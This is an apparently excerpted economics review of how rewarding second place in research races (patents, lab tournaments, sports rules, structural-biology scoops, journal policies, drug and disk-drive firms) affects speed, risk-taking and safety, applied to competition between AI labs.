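This arrangement covers the inventor's costs only if reinvention costs nearly as much as the original research. If the original research cost 30 but copying cost 1, the patent holder would need 17 licensees to keep others out and would earn only about 20. Maurer and Scotchmer therefore distinguish reinvention from copying. A firm could use a "clean room", where engineers work without access to competitors' patents, to prove that it did not copy. But they acknowledge that just knowing a product works can help a second inventor, as with the atomic bomb.

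If several firms race for the patent, the defence lets every firm that succeeds sell the product. With research costs of 30, three firms would enter a winner-take-all race, since each has a one-in-three chance of earning 100. Only two would enter if successful firms competed with each other, because a third would reduce each firm's profit to 25, which is less than the research costs.

The 60/40 cash split had the opposite effect on entry because it leaves the firms' combined profit unchanged, whereas competition lowers it. If the sellers agreed to keep prices at the monopoly level, each of three firms would earn 33 and the third would enter after all.

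Maurer and Scotchmer warn that the defence could slow innovation by reducing the inventor's profit. Their model cannot measure this effect because it does not include timing. For a dangerous technology, slower invention and fewer competitors could both be benefits.

*Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement* proposes limiting the defence to people who make the invention before they have notice that someone else already has. This would preserve more of the first inventor's reward, but also give inventors a reason to announce their discoveries quickly. According to the article, the defence would weaken incentives most for inventions that several people are likely to make. Advances in AI may often be of this kind, since several companies work on similar systems.

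### Prior-user rights

A prior-user right is narrower still, protecting people who were already using an invention when someone else patented it. It can sharply reduce the reward for being first while preserving most of the reward for inventing.

Suppose that two firms work independently and each has a 50% chance of success. Under an exclusive patent, a firm that succeeds earns 100 if the other fails. If both succeed, each has an even chance of winning the patent and so earns 50 on average. A success is therefore worth 75 on average. If prior-user rights let both successful firms sell the product, each earns 44 when both succeed, and a success is worth 72 on average. The average reward for succeeding falls by only 3, but the extra reward for beating another successful firm falls from 100 to zero.

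The calculation assumes that both firms always finish in time to qualify for prior-user rights. A firm that is a year behind might not, so it would still have reason to hurry. These rights would therefore reduce haste most among labs that expect to finish at almost the same time.

### The case for winner-take-all

Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, argue that letting later inventors share the market can turn a race into a waiting game. Each firm may prefer to let someone else invent first, as in the 60/40 race, where losing today was worth more than continuing to compete. Sharing may also encourage firms to spend money duplicating an existing invention. Taking both effects into account, they find that winner-take-all is better in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

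Franzoni and Denicolò (2011), in *Rewarding Innovation Efficiently: The Case for Exclusive Rights*, add that the loser's "consolation prize" weakens the incentive to innovate. They adjust a test that compares the harm from high prices with the incentive those prices create, measuring the incentive by the gap between winning and losing instead of by total profit. In the earlier example, a monopoly worth 100 costs society 50 in lost sales, or 0.50 per unit of profit. The runner-up patent with a two-year window costs society 36 on average and produces a combined profit of 94, so it costs only 0.38 per unit of profit. But the gap between winning and losing is only 50, so the runner-up patent costs 0.72 per unit of incentive and looks worse than the exclusive patent.

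In *Rewarding innovation efficiently: Research spill-overs and exclusive IP rights* (2011), Denicolò and Franzoni favour exclusive rights when potential imitators offer little competition, research investment is large and firms learn little from each other's research. AI development only partly fits these conditions. Investment is very large, but other developers surpassed GPT-4 quickly, which suggests that imitators are strong competitors.

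Firms sometimes wait for reasons other than weaker protection. In *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development*, Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2019) expect firms to wait when demand is growing fast and hard to predict, and they recommend a minimum cost of imitation in that case. If demand is more stable and firms have too strong an incentive to imitate, they recommend making imitation expensive enough to cause preemption, possibly with the winner taking all.

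These recommendations treat earlier invention as a benefit. Suppose instead that an invention made today would have a 40% chance of causing a disaster, and that safety research halves this chance every two years. If the firms ignore the danger when choosing their speed, the two-firm race at the start of this section ends in disaster 27% of the time under winner-take-all, 23% if the loser is guaranteed 40 and the winner still gets 100, and 16% with a 60/40 split. The race becomes safer because of the weak incentives that Denicolò and Franzoni criticise.

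However, their objection to duplication becomes stronger if every completed system carries its own risk of disaster, because a reward for the second inventor then pays a lab to complete another risky system. A cash payment or a share of the winner's profits would avoid this, because the losing lab could collect it without finishing its own system.

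## Experiments and rule changes that altered the value of second place

Tournament theory predicts that flatter prizes reduce risk-taking, and that a smaller gap between first and last place reduces effort. Economists have tested these predictions by paying volunteers to compete under different prize schemes. Sports leagues and companies have also changed or varied the gap between prizes, which provides further evidence.

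### Choosing effort and risk together

In *Grind or Gamble?* (2016), Andersson, Holm and Wengström had 237 people at the University of Copenhagen compete in groups of three for the highest score. Each player could pay to raise their average score and, separately, to increase how far luck could move their score above or below that average. The instructions compared these choices to moving an old cannon forward, which lengthens every shot, and fitting it with a longer barrel, which produces more very long and very short shots.

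A player's score was their effort plus a random number between −50 and 50. Buying 10 units of spread widened that range to between −60 and 60. Players could buy up to 30 units each of effort and spread, and *x* units of either cost *x*²/20 Danish crowns. The prizes always added up to 360 crowns, or about $61. Each group played five rounds under each of four prize schemes.

| Prizes (crowns) | Predicted effort | Actual effort | Predicted spread | Actual spread |
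|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360/0/0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 210/120/30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 180/180/0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150/120/90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

Players gambled most under winner-take-all, as the theory predicts. Paying second place as much as first cut the spread they bought by 31% and left their effort almost unchanged. Andersson and colleagues consider this scheme, which punishes only the player who comes last, the best of the four schemes for a contest organiser. It combined high effort with little gambling, and players in the same group behaved more alike.

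The public might rank the schemes differently if effort meant developing dangerous AI faster. Only the 150/120/90 scheme clearly reduced effort, by 21% compared with winner-take-all, whereas the theory predicted an 80% reduction. Halving the gap between first and last prize, from 360 to 180, had no detectable effect on effort. If haste responds to prizes the same way, making prizes moderately more equal might do little to slow a race. However, effort under the 150/120/90 scheme was still falling by about 0.6 units per round when players moved on, so a longer experiment might have found a larger effect.

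The effect on gambling was also small compared with the luck that players could not avoid. Reducing the extra spread from 5.5 to 3.8 units narrows the full range of luck by only about 3%. The difference between the 360/0/0 and 210/120/30 schemes is less certain than the others because it was not significant when Andersson and colleagues compared only the first scheme each group played.

Some of the gambling under the flatter schemes was probably a mistake. Players bought less spread as they gained experience. Those who did better on a test of careful reasoning also bought less, except under winner-take-all, where buying some spread is the best strategy.

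Hvide's theory predicts that people who gamble more will work less. Andersson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Petra Nieken in which players who chose a high-variance option did work less. However, about half of the players were still not choosing that option after 27 rounds. In Copenhagen, the 180/180/0 scheme was the only one under which individual players worked less when they gambled more. Across all schemes, the players who worked hardest also tended to gamble most, with a correlation of 0.29. Andersson and colleagues suggest that a desire to win drives both. The AI labs most inclined to hurry might therefore also be the most inclined to gamble.

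At the end, players ranked the schemes for a final set of rounds. While 29% ranked the 180/180/0 scheme first and 22% ranked winner-take-all first, the differences in popularity were not significant. These players did not strongly prefer flatter prizes, even though winner-take-all should have led them to spend the most on competing.

### Sharing the prize in proportion to performance

In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) studied only effort. They paired up 144 Purdue University students in each round to compete for a prize of 100 francs, an experimental currency. Each student chose an effort *e* from 0 to 100, which cost *e*²/100 francs. A computer then multiplied this effort by a random number to get the student's performance.

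Each student took part in three types of contest. In one, the better performer won the whole prize. In another, a lottery decided the winner, and each student's chance of winning equalled their share of the pair's total performance. In the third, the two students split the prize according to those shares. Half the sessions involved less luck, with random numbers between 0.5 and 1.5, and half involved more, with numbers between 0 and 2. The table gives average effort, with the theoretical prediction in brackets, and average earnings after the cost of effort.

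| How students won the prize | Effort, less luck | Effort, more luck | Earnings, less luck | Earnings, more luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer takes all | 62.4 (70.7) | 51.2 (50.0) | 6.7 | 20.8 |
| Lottery | 51.3 (34.6) | 46.1 (31.1) | 19.7 | 25.8 |
| Proportional shares | 45.2 (34.6) | 42.4 (31.1) | 27.1 | 28.9 |

Students put in less effort for proportional shares than when the better performer took everything. The reduction was 28% when luck mattered less and 17% when it mattered more, so sharing made more difference when a small advantage in effort was more likely to decide the winner. Both reductions were about half of what the theory predicts. Students earned more under sharing because they spent less on competing, which would give contestants a reason to agree to it in advance.

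Like a fixed payment for second place, a proportional share narrows the gap between the two payoffs, but it also gives a competitor with a tiny lead only a slightly larger share. The experiment does not separate these two effects. The lottery comes closer, because a given performance earns a student the same expected prize as under proportional sharing. Students still worked 8–12% less hard when they were certain to receive a share than under the lottery.

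Some of the effort had nothing to do with money. When Cason and colleagues held a contest with no prize, almost 60% of the students still spent money to compete. The 15 who spent the most in that contest also put in about nine more units of effort than the others in the contests with real prizes. Raising the payoff for second place might therefore do little to slow a lab whose leaders care about being first for its own sake.

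### Choosing only how much to gamble

Fang and colleagues tested their model of gambling with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student designed a gamble by placing 100 markers, each worth a 1% chance, on scores from 0 to 50, with an average score of at most 9. A cautious student could put every marker on 9, while a bold one could put most on 0 and a few on high scores. A computer then drew a score from each student's gamble, and the highest won. Students kept the same group and prize scheme for 20 rounds.

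Five of the seven schemes divided 400 units of experimental money among four players. The table shows how widely the chosen scores varied, measured by their standard deviation.

| Prizes, first to fourth | Predicted variation | Actual variation |
|---|---|---|
| 370/10/10/10 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 270/90/30/10 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 190/130/70/10 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 150/140/100/10 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 130/130/130/10 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

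Moving from the first scheme to the second reduced variation by 35%, more than the 27% the model predicts. This step accounts for 60% of the total reduction between the steepest and the flattest scheme, although second place still received only a third of the winner's prize. The next step, to 190/130/70/10, made no significant further difference. A modest second prize may therefore be enough to discourage gambling.

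The effect was much larger in Wuhan than in Copenhagen, probably because the students in Wuhan had more control over their risk. They could change all of the randomness in their results for free, while the players in Copenhagen had to pay to add a little randomness to a large amount they could not remove. Flatter prizes would therefore reduce risk-taking most among AI labs that can choose freely between reliable and speculative projects.

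As the model predicts, the flattest scheme also had a tail of very poor scores, which could be a serious drawback if the worst results were accidents.

The last two schemes tested the effect of adding players, which increased gambling only when the number of large prizes stayed the same. When two students competed for prizes of 370 and 10, the variation was 6.2. It rose to 9.2 when four players competed for one prize of 370 and three of 10. But when six players competed for three prizes of 370 and three of 10, the variation was 6.0, about the same as with two players.

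Last place paid 10 in all seven schemes, so the experiment did not test the model's prediction that a higher guaranteed payment for last place can increase gambling.

### Gambling for other reasons

In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed a contest in which gambling could only hurt players. In each round, they gave 192 students at the University of Stavanger 100 units each and let them bet any amount on a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. The student in each group with the most units afterwards won a cash prize, and the others got nothing.

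Betting nothing was always the best strategy. If all four players in a group bet nothing, each has a 25% chance of the prize, but if only one player bets, that player's chance is 20%. If the other three all bet, a player who bets nothing has a 51% chance of winning, because that is how often the other three all lose.

Most students bet anyway. In groups of four that heard after each round how many units the winner had finished with, only 7–11% bet nothing in the first round, and the average bet over 15 rounds was about 51 units. In groups of four without this information, the average was 37. In groups of two without it, the average was 18, and by the last round three quarters of the students were betting nothing. But in one version of the game played in groups of four, students who never found the best strategy raised their average bet from 67 units in the first five rounds to 81 in the last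 five.

Eriksen and Kvaløy conclude that competition itself encourages risk-taking, perhaps because people believe that winners must take risks. But players may have bet more in groups of four than in groups of two because betting cost them less. If nobody else bet, it cost a player about 15 Norwegian kroner a round in a group of two, but only 5 in a group of four. This difference does not explain why hearing about winners increased betting. That effect suggests that publicity about successful gambles could encourage labs to take risks that do not improve their chances.

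Eriksen and Kvaløy always set the value of second place at zero, but their results show that some gambling does not depend on the prizes and might continue after the prizes change. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) found more direct evidence in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*. Each player watched the value of a project go up and down, with a tendency to fall, and decided when to stop it. In the contest, the player who stopped at the higher value won a prize, so both players had a reason to wait for a rise. Without a rival, stopping immediately was the best choice, but players still took risks in a similar pattern. When the project was falling fastest, they were even less likely to stop immediately on their own than in the contest.

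Risk-taking also depends on the contestants' standing. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, let two players choose between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes after giving one of them a lead. They found that the choice depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' risky strategies tended to succeed or fail together. Embrey and colleagues report that the players who were behind generally took more risk.

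Leaders do not always play safe, because copying a rival's gamble can protect a small lead. Suppose one player leads by 1 point and the risky strategy is equally likely to add or subtract 3. If the trailing player takes the risk, the leader has a 50% chance of winning by playing safe. Copying the gamble raises that chance to 75% if the two results are independent, and to 100% if they are always the same. With a lead of 4 points, the leader is certain to win by playing safe. A leading AI lab might therefore copy a close rival's risky method, especially if it expects the method to work for both labs or for neither.

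### A game about an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play the heads of two competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and the other won no prize. If they were tied, they split the 100 units.

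A player who won or tied could suffer a "setback" that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who lost the race faced no setback, however often they had chosen unsafe development.

Fernández Domingos and Han varied only this maximum risk, not the prize, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger reward for second place would make people more careful. But its rules can be used to calculate how a better second prize would change the incentives. The table compares always choosing safe development with always choosing unsafe development in a race of nine rounds, the expected length. It assumes that the loser's prize in the 60/40 split is not affected by any setback.

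| Maximum risk | What the rival always chooses | Safe / unsafe payoff, 100/0 split | Safe / unsafe payoff, 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Safe | 59 / 109 | 59 / 73 |
| 10% | Unsafe | 5 / 61 | 45 / 61 |
| 60% | Safe | 59 / 49 | 59 / 33 |
| 60% | Unsafe | 5 / 27 | 45 / 27 |
| 90% | Safe | 59 / 12 | 59 / 8 |
| 90% | Unsafe | 5 / 7 | 45 / 7 |

With the original prize and a risk of 60% or 90%, a player does best by matching the rival's choice. The 60/40 split would make safe development better at both risk levels, whatever the rival did. With a risk of 10%, unsafe development would remain better, but by a smaller margin.

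The actual players did not behave as Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data. They expected fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Nor did a player's general willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand, predict unsafe choices. They then added the 10% version of the game, in which unsafe choices were somewhat more common. (One caption in the paper states the opposite, but the regressions and the discussion agree on this direction.)

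After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Players may have acted out of fear or retaliation, but they could also have been responding sensibly to the prize, since matching the rival often paid best. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance.

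The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were significantly more likely to choose unsafe development in only one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048), and only after a round in which both players had chosen safe development. In a simpler version, players who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices, but the difference was not significant.

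### Language models in the same game

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. It was 73–83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

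The strategies behind these averages differed. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, as two players would if they expected to match each other. GPT-5-nano was cautious in nearly every race. People varied much more from player to player than any of the models did.

When Pham and colleagues used a short instruction to tell the models that the head of their company had a strong appetite for risk, instead of a very weak one, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. An experiment that used these models to test the effect of prizes could therefore give very different results depending on how the researchers described the company.

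It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models they compared with people.

The rate of unsafe development did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The winner's prize was again fixed at 100, but the payments in each round changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of competition.

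### Rule changes in football and ice hockey

Sports leagues have changed the value of results for professionals with far more at stake. Football leagues used to award two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss. In 1981 England raised a win to three points, which reduced the value of a draw from half a win to a third. Most other leagues followed by the mid-1990s.

The change made risk-taking more attractive. Suppose a team that is level late in a match can attack with all its players, which will lead to either a win or a loss. Under the old rule, attacking was worthwhile only if the team had a better than 50% chance of winning. Under the new rule, a chance above 33% is enough.

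The economists Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied the change in Spain by comparing league matches with cup matches, where the points rule did not apply. They found that teams attacked more but also committed more fouls, and that teams in the lead defended more. The number of goals did not rise. The larger gap between winning and drawing encouraged teams to obstruct their opponents as well as to play better. A smaller gap between the rewards for first and second place might reduce both kinds of effort.

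Ice hockey provides a test of guaranteeing the loser a minimum reward. In the National Hockey League, a win was worth two points and a tie one, while a team that lost in overtime used to receive nothing. From the 1999–2000 season, the league gave one point to a team that lost in overtime. A team that attacked in overtime then no longer risked losing its point, since a loss was worth as much as a tie.

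Jason Abrevaya's 2004 study of this change found that more overtime games ended with a winner, as the league had hoped, but more games also reached overtime. Teams that were tied near the end of normal time now had a reason to play cautiously, because reaching overtime guaranteed each of them a point and a chance at a second. In the same season, the league cut overtime skaters from five a side to four, which probably led to more goals by itself.

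A guaranteed minimum therefore made teams cautious while they could still lose it and bolder once they had secured it. In the earlier example of two AI labs, a guaranteed payment made each lab more careful because a disaster would have destroyed it. A lab that would receive the same payment even after a failed gamble would be more like a hockey team in overtime.

### Racing drivers and executives

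Brian Becker and Mark Huselid (1992) compared American motor races, including NASCAR stock-car races, that had different gaps between the prizes. Drivers performed better but drove less safely when the gaps were larger, although the improvement in performance levelled off. This evidence is closer to the problem of shared hazard than the laboratory contests are, because a reckless driver can injure others. But organisers do not set prizes at random, so races with larger gaps might also have had different tracks or drivers.

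Studies of executive pay treat promotion as the prize. Omesh Kini and Ryan Williams found in 2012 that companies took more risk when the pay gap between the chief executive and the executives just below was larger. In 2018, Jeffrey Coles, Zhichuan Li and Albert Wang found that companies performed better and took more risk when their chief executive's pay was further below that of the best-paid chief executives in the same industry.

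Boards of directors set executives' pay, and those that want a company to take risks may offer larger rewards for success, so it is harder to tell how much of the risk-taking the pay gap itself causes. The prize in these studies also goes to executives personally, whereas a policy that gave a lab's shareholders more money for finishing second would not necessarily change the rewards of the people who run it.

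### Stakes, losses and entry

The laboratory experiments that changed the prizes provide the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled which prize scheme each person faced. But the sums were small: the top prize was about $61 in Copenhagen and $28 in Wuhan. Players with more at stake might make fewer mistakes, which would bring their behaviour closer to the theory, or they might care so much about winning that no payment could offset it. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an AI lab's response than for its size.

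In all the laboratory contests, a failed gamble cost the player money but caused no wider disaster. Even in the AI race experiment, a setback did not affect the rival's earnings. AI labs might be more cautious if they feared harming others, or less cautious if they expected others to bear most of the damage. Fouls and crashes in sports do harm rivals, but the damage is limited and referees or race officials can punish those responsible.

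A better second prize also could not attract new competitors in these studies, because the researchers set the number of participants in each contest, and football and hockey leagues control their own membership. Gambling increased in the Wuhan contest when more players joined without additional good prizes, which suggests that excluding new entrants matters.

A more direct test would run the AI race with both a 100/0 and a 60/40 split of the prize, and let one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. Letting people choose whether to join would also show how many more enter when the second prize is larger.

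## Field studies of research races in science and industry

Scientists who race to publish a discovery choose their own projects and have careers at stake, unlike volunteers in laboratory contests. In structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, records are good enough to show both what second place is worth and how carefully competitors work.

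Journals require structural biologists to upload each new structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper appears, or for a year if no paper does. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used this delay to identify races. They looked for teams that had uploaded the same or a very similar protein, where the losing team did so before the winner's structure became public and so could not have copied it. The archive also contains the work of teams that gave up after losing, which a search of published papers would miss. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

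### What the second team loses

Losing teams were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish than winning teams, 88% of which published. Their papers were 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals and received 21% fewer citations over five years. The winner received about 56% of the two papers' citations and the loser 44%. This split is slightly more even than the 60/40 split in the earlier examples, although theorists often describe scientific races as winner-take-all.

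Winning teams had slightly stronger records, so Hill and Stein would have expected them to get about 6% more citations anyway. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results.

Scientists on losing teams also received 20% fewer citations to the other papers they published over the next five years. The gap was 34% for newcomers to the field and 16% for experienced scientists. Newcomers who lost were 12% less likely to publish anything in the life sciences during those years. First place is therefore worth more to a newcomer than the split of citations between the competing papers suggests.

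Reputation could matter more than finishing first. When a well-known team raced a little-known one, it received 65% of their combined citations if it won and 54% if it lost. The little-known team received only 46% when it won, less than its rival received for finishing second. Finishing first still added 11 percentage points for either team.

An established AI company might similarly keep most of its customers after a rival released a better model. But the 56/44 split is not an estimate of the prize curve in AI, because it measures credit rather than market power. A biologist who wins a race cannot stop others from using the discovery, or buy up scarce equipment as a leading AI company might, and readers can cite both papers at no extra cost.

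Some teams lost before they had uploaded anything, so they could still change their plans. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost after uploading. They were more likely to add more structures or to study what the protein does, and some used the winner's structure to help solve their own. Their papers still received 28% fewer citations than the winners' papers, but the gap might have been larger if they had not adapted. AI labs that fall behind can also learn from the leader or specialise, which gives second place some value even without a policy to reward it.

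### What scientists expect to lose

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and then that a rival had beaten them with a paper in *Science*. The 822 respondents were much more pessimistic than the records justify. The table's last column covers the races most like the imagined one, those in which one of the papers appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser was beaten soon after uploading.

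| | Scientists' estimate | All races | Most similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by finishing second | 59% | 21% | 14% |
| Implied split of citations | 71/29 | 56/44 | 54/46 |

Some of the difference may come from the survey. Only 9% of the scientists contacted replied, and the most anxious may have been the most willing to answer. Respondents may also have been thinking of rival papers that overlapped with theirs without describing the same protein. Their fears about journal prestige were closer to the truth. They expected to fall almost three standard deviations, and losers in the most similar races fell by 1.2. If hiring committees care more about the journal than about citations, the real prize curve is steeper than 54/46.

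Even so, the surveyed scientists greatly overestimated the gap between first and second place, putting it at 42 percentage points when it is actually 12. People decide how much to hurry based on the payoffs they expect. By the rule in the first worked example, a scientist who learned the true figure would expect to gain almost three quarters less from hurrying. Correcting beliefs might therefore achieve some of the effect of changing payoffs, at much lower cost. The survey did not test whether scientists slow down when they hear the real figures.

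This would be harder in AI because nobody has yet seen how the gains from far more capable AI will be divided, whereas structural biologists can look up more than a thousand finished races. Better information would also make developers rush more if it showed that the winner would take nearly everything.

### How the threat of a rival affects speed and quality

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, ask whether this competition makes scientists careless. In their model, a scientist who works longer on a project improves its quality but risks finishing second. Let θ₁ be the credit for finishing first, θ₂ the credit for finishing second and *g* the chance that a rival is working on the same project. The rival may have started up to Δ years earlier or later. With a discount rate of *r*, the scientist stops when the proportional growth in quality falls to

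*r* + *g*·(θ₁ − θ₂)/(2Δ·[θ₁·(1 − *g*/2) + θ₂·*g*/2]).

The second term is the loss from delay that is due to the race. It grows with the gap between the two rewards and with the chance of having a rival. A project's importance does not appear in the formula because it multiplies both rewards equally. In this model, researchers rush important projects only because those projects attract more competitors.

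Suppose that a project reaches 63% of its potential quality after one year, 86% after two and 95% after three. There is a 50% chance of a rival, who may have started up to a year earlier or later, and the discount rate is 5%.

| Credit for second place, compared with first | Time spent on the project | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
| No possible rival | 3.0 years | 95% |
| 79% (as in the citation records) | 2.4 years | 90% |
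| 41% (as scientists believe) | 1.7 years | 82% |
| Nothing | 1.3 years | 72% |

A better second prize also attracts entrants in this model. But even if raising the second prize from 41% to 79% guaranteed that a rival would enter, quality would still rise to 86%.

To test the model, Hill and Stein needed to know how much competition scientists expected on each project. The archive does not record this, so they used each project's "potential" instead, which is the number of citations they predicted its structure would attract. They based this prediction on facts known before the project began, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. The archive also scores each structure on how sharp the experimental data are, how well the proposed shape fits data held back for checking, and how many of its bonds have implausible angles. These scores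 measure the quality of the work, regardless of its importance.

Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were over 60% more likely to end in a race than projects at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months faster, but the quality of those projects was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap also appeared among projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing popular topics cannot fully explain it.

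The difference in quality might instead arise because important proteins are harder to solve. Allowing for molecule size reduced the difference by only about 10%, but size may not capture every kind of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore studied structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that solve a wide variety of proteins for others to use. These groups have less reason to care about being first, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists.

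Quality fell much less steeply with potential in the structural-genomics groups than elsewhere, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the whole decline. These groups also spent slightly longer on high-potential projects, while other scientists spent less time on them. Hill and Stein attribute these differences to competition, which they estimate makes scientists finish high-potential projects about four months sooner and lowers the projects' quality by 0.4 standard deviations. These estimates may be too low, since the structural-genomics groups probably care somewhat about being first too.

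One weakness in the evidence is that, on a simple comparison, structures that ended up in a race were no worse than structures that did not. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the risk of a rival, and that whether one turns up is a poor measure of that risk. This is plausible, but it means the result depends on potential, or some other feature of the protein, being a good proxy for expected competition.

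A survey experiment avoids this difficulty by changing what people believe. Hill and Stein told some scientists that another team was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and told others that this was unlikely. Among 309 structural biologists, those expecting a rival said they would submit their paper after 11 months instead of 17. Their planned checks fell by 3.4% overall, and by 5–10% for repeating key experiments or running additional ones. Results were similar in most of the other fields surveyed. The projects were imaginary, and the large fall in time alongside the small fall in checks suggests that people can hurry without giving up much care. The experiment also did not vary the reward for second place.

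The damage in structural biology was mostly reversible. Later teams published better versions of many rushed structures, which closed about three quarters of the gap in quality. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the total cost of this repeated work at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Other researchers and their funders, rather than the scientists who hurried, paid much of this cost. A company can also correct many faults in an AI model after releasing it, but it could not reverse a catastrophe.

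Structural biologists once had a different remedy for haste. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, the most uncertain step in determining its structure, other teams usually let it finish the work. The team didn't need to rush because its first place was secure, but second place was no more valuable than before. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. In AI, a similar custom would require rivals to let the leader finish developing a technology that they fear the leader might use against them.

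### Journals that protect the second team

Several journals have tried to make second place more valuable. Marder (2017), in *Beyond scoops to best practices*, wrote that many scientists know colleagues who rushed out a study without the necessary controls because they feared losing a race. *eLife* therefore does not penalise a paper because a rival published similar findings a few weeks or months earlier. *PLOS Biology* adopted a formal policy in *The importance of being second* (2018), reasoning that readers can have more confidence in a result when two independent studies reach it.

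The rules differ in which rival work they cover. *Nature Communications* promised in *Strength in numbers* (2020) to disregard competing work that appears while a paper is under review or being revised, so a team still has reason to hurry until it submits. The policy in PLOS's *Complementary Research* also covers rival work published up to six months before submission, which gives a team that loses a race up to six months to finish its checks and submit. The limit makes copying difficult, since structural biology projects take well over a year on average from collecting the data to uploading a structure. In *Publishing in the time of COVID-19*, *eLife* went further and extended its protection to cases where a rival had posted a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed, before the other team submitted.

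Such policies could in principle remove most of the citation penalty. When both teams in a race published in ranked journals, the loser's paper received 16% fewer citations. Among papers in the same journal, the difference was 4%. If every journal treated the two papers equally, the winner's share of their combined citations might therefore fall from about 54% to 51%. But the leading journals would have to take part, and Hill and Stein found that these journals rarely, if ever, accept a paper from a team that had lost the race before submitting.

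It is less clear whether the policies have made scientists more careful. *Fifteen years in, what next for PLOS Biology?* says the journal's policy relieves the intense pressure to publish first, but the policy was then less than a year old. Hill and Stein's data on races end in 2017, before it began. Comparing structures from before and after 2018 could show whether scientists now take longer and produce better work. Researchers would also need to check whether those scientists knew about the protection, because a rule they had not heard of would not change the reward they expect for coming second.

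Some laboratories have themselves narrowed the gap in rewards between first and second place. According to Marder, a growing number of competing teams submit their papers to *eLife* together and announce the findings jointly. Agreeing to tie removes the reason to hurry at the end of a race, but each team must trust the other not to publish first.

### Whether companies race

In industry, the prize is profit, which is closer to what AI companies compete for. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson examined the internal records of ten large drug companies. If the companies had been racing, each should have responded to its rivals' spending on the same kind of drug. But they found only a weak relationship between a company's spending and its rivals' after accounting for scientific opportunities open to everyone. A company's research also tended to be more productive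 when its rivals succeeded, which suggests that the companies were learning from one another.

One possible reason is that second place can pay well in the drug industry. Lipitor was the fifth drug of its type to reach the American market and became the best-selling medicine in the world. The finding is therefore consistent with the idea that a flatter prize curve weakens racing, but Cockburn and Henderson did not test that idea, because they did not compare drugs with steeper and flatter curves.

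In *Trials and Terminations* (2021), Joshua Krieger studied how drug companies react when a competitor abandons a drug. They became more than twice as likely to drop their own projects if the failed drug had targeted the same disease with the same technology, even though the failure left more of the market for them. They treated it mainly as evidence that the approach did not work. This casts some doubt on Tan's worry that a limited AI disaster could speed up the race. But drug companies have other projects to turn to, and they don't fear that a rival's next attempt will harm them.

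In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner found clearer signs of a race among makers of computer disk drives. From 1971 to 1988, companies behind the leader were the most likely to bring out a drive that stored data more densely. This fits Reinganum's prediction that an established leader invests less than its challengers. The finding is only about speed, since a denser drive may be more or less reliable than the one it replaces.

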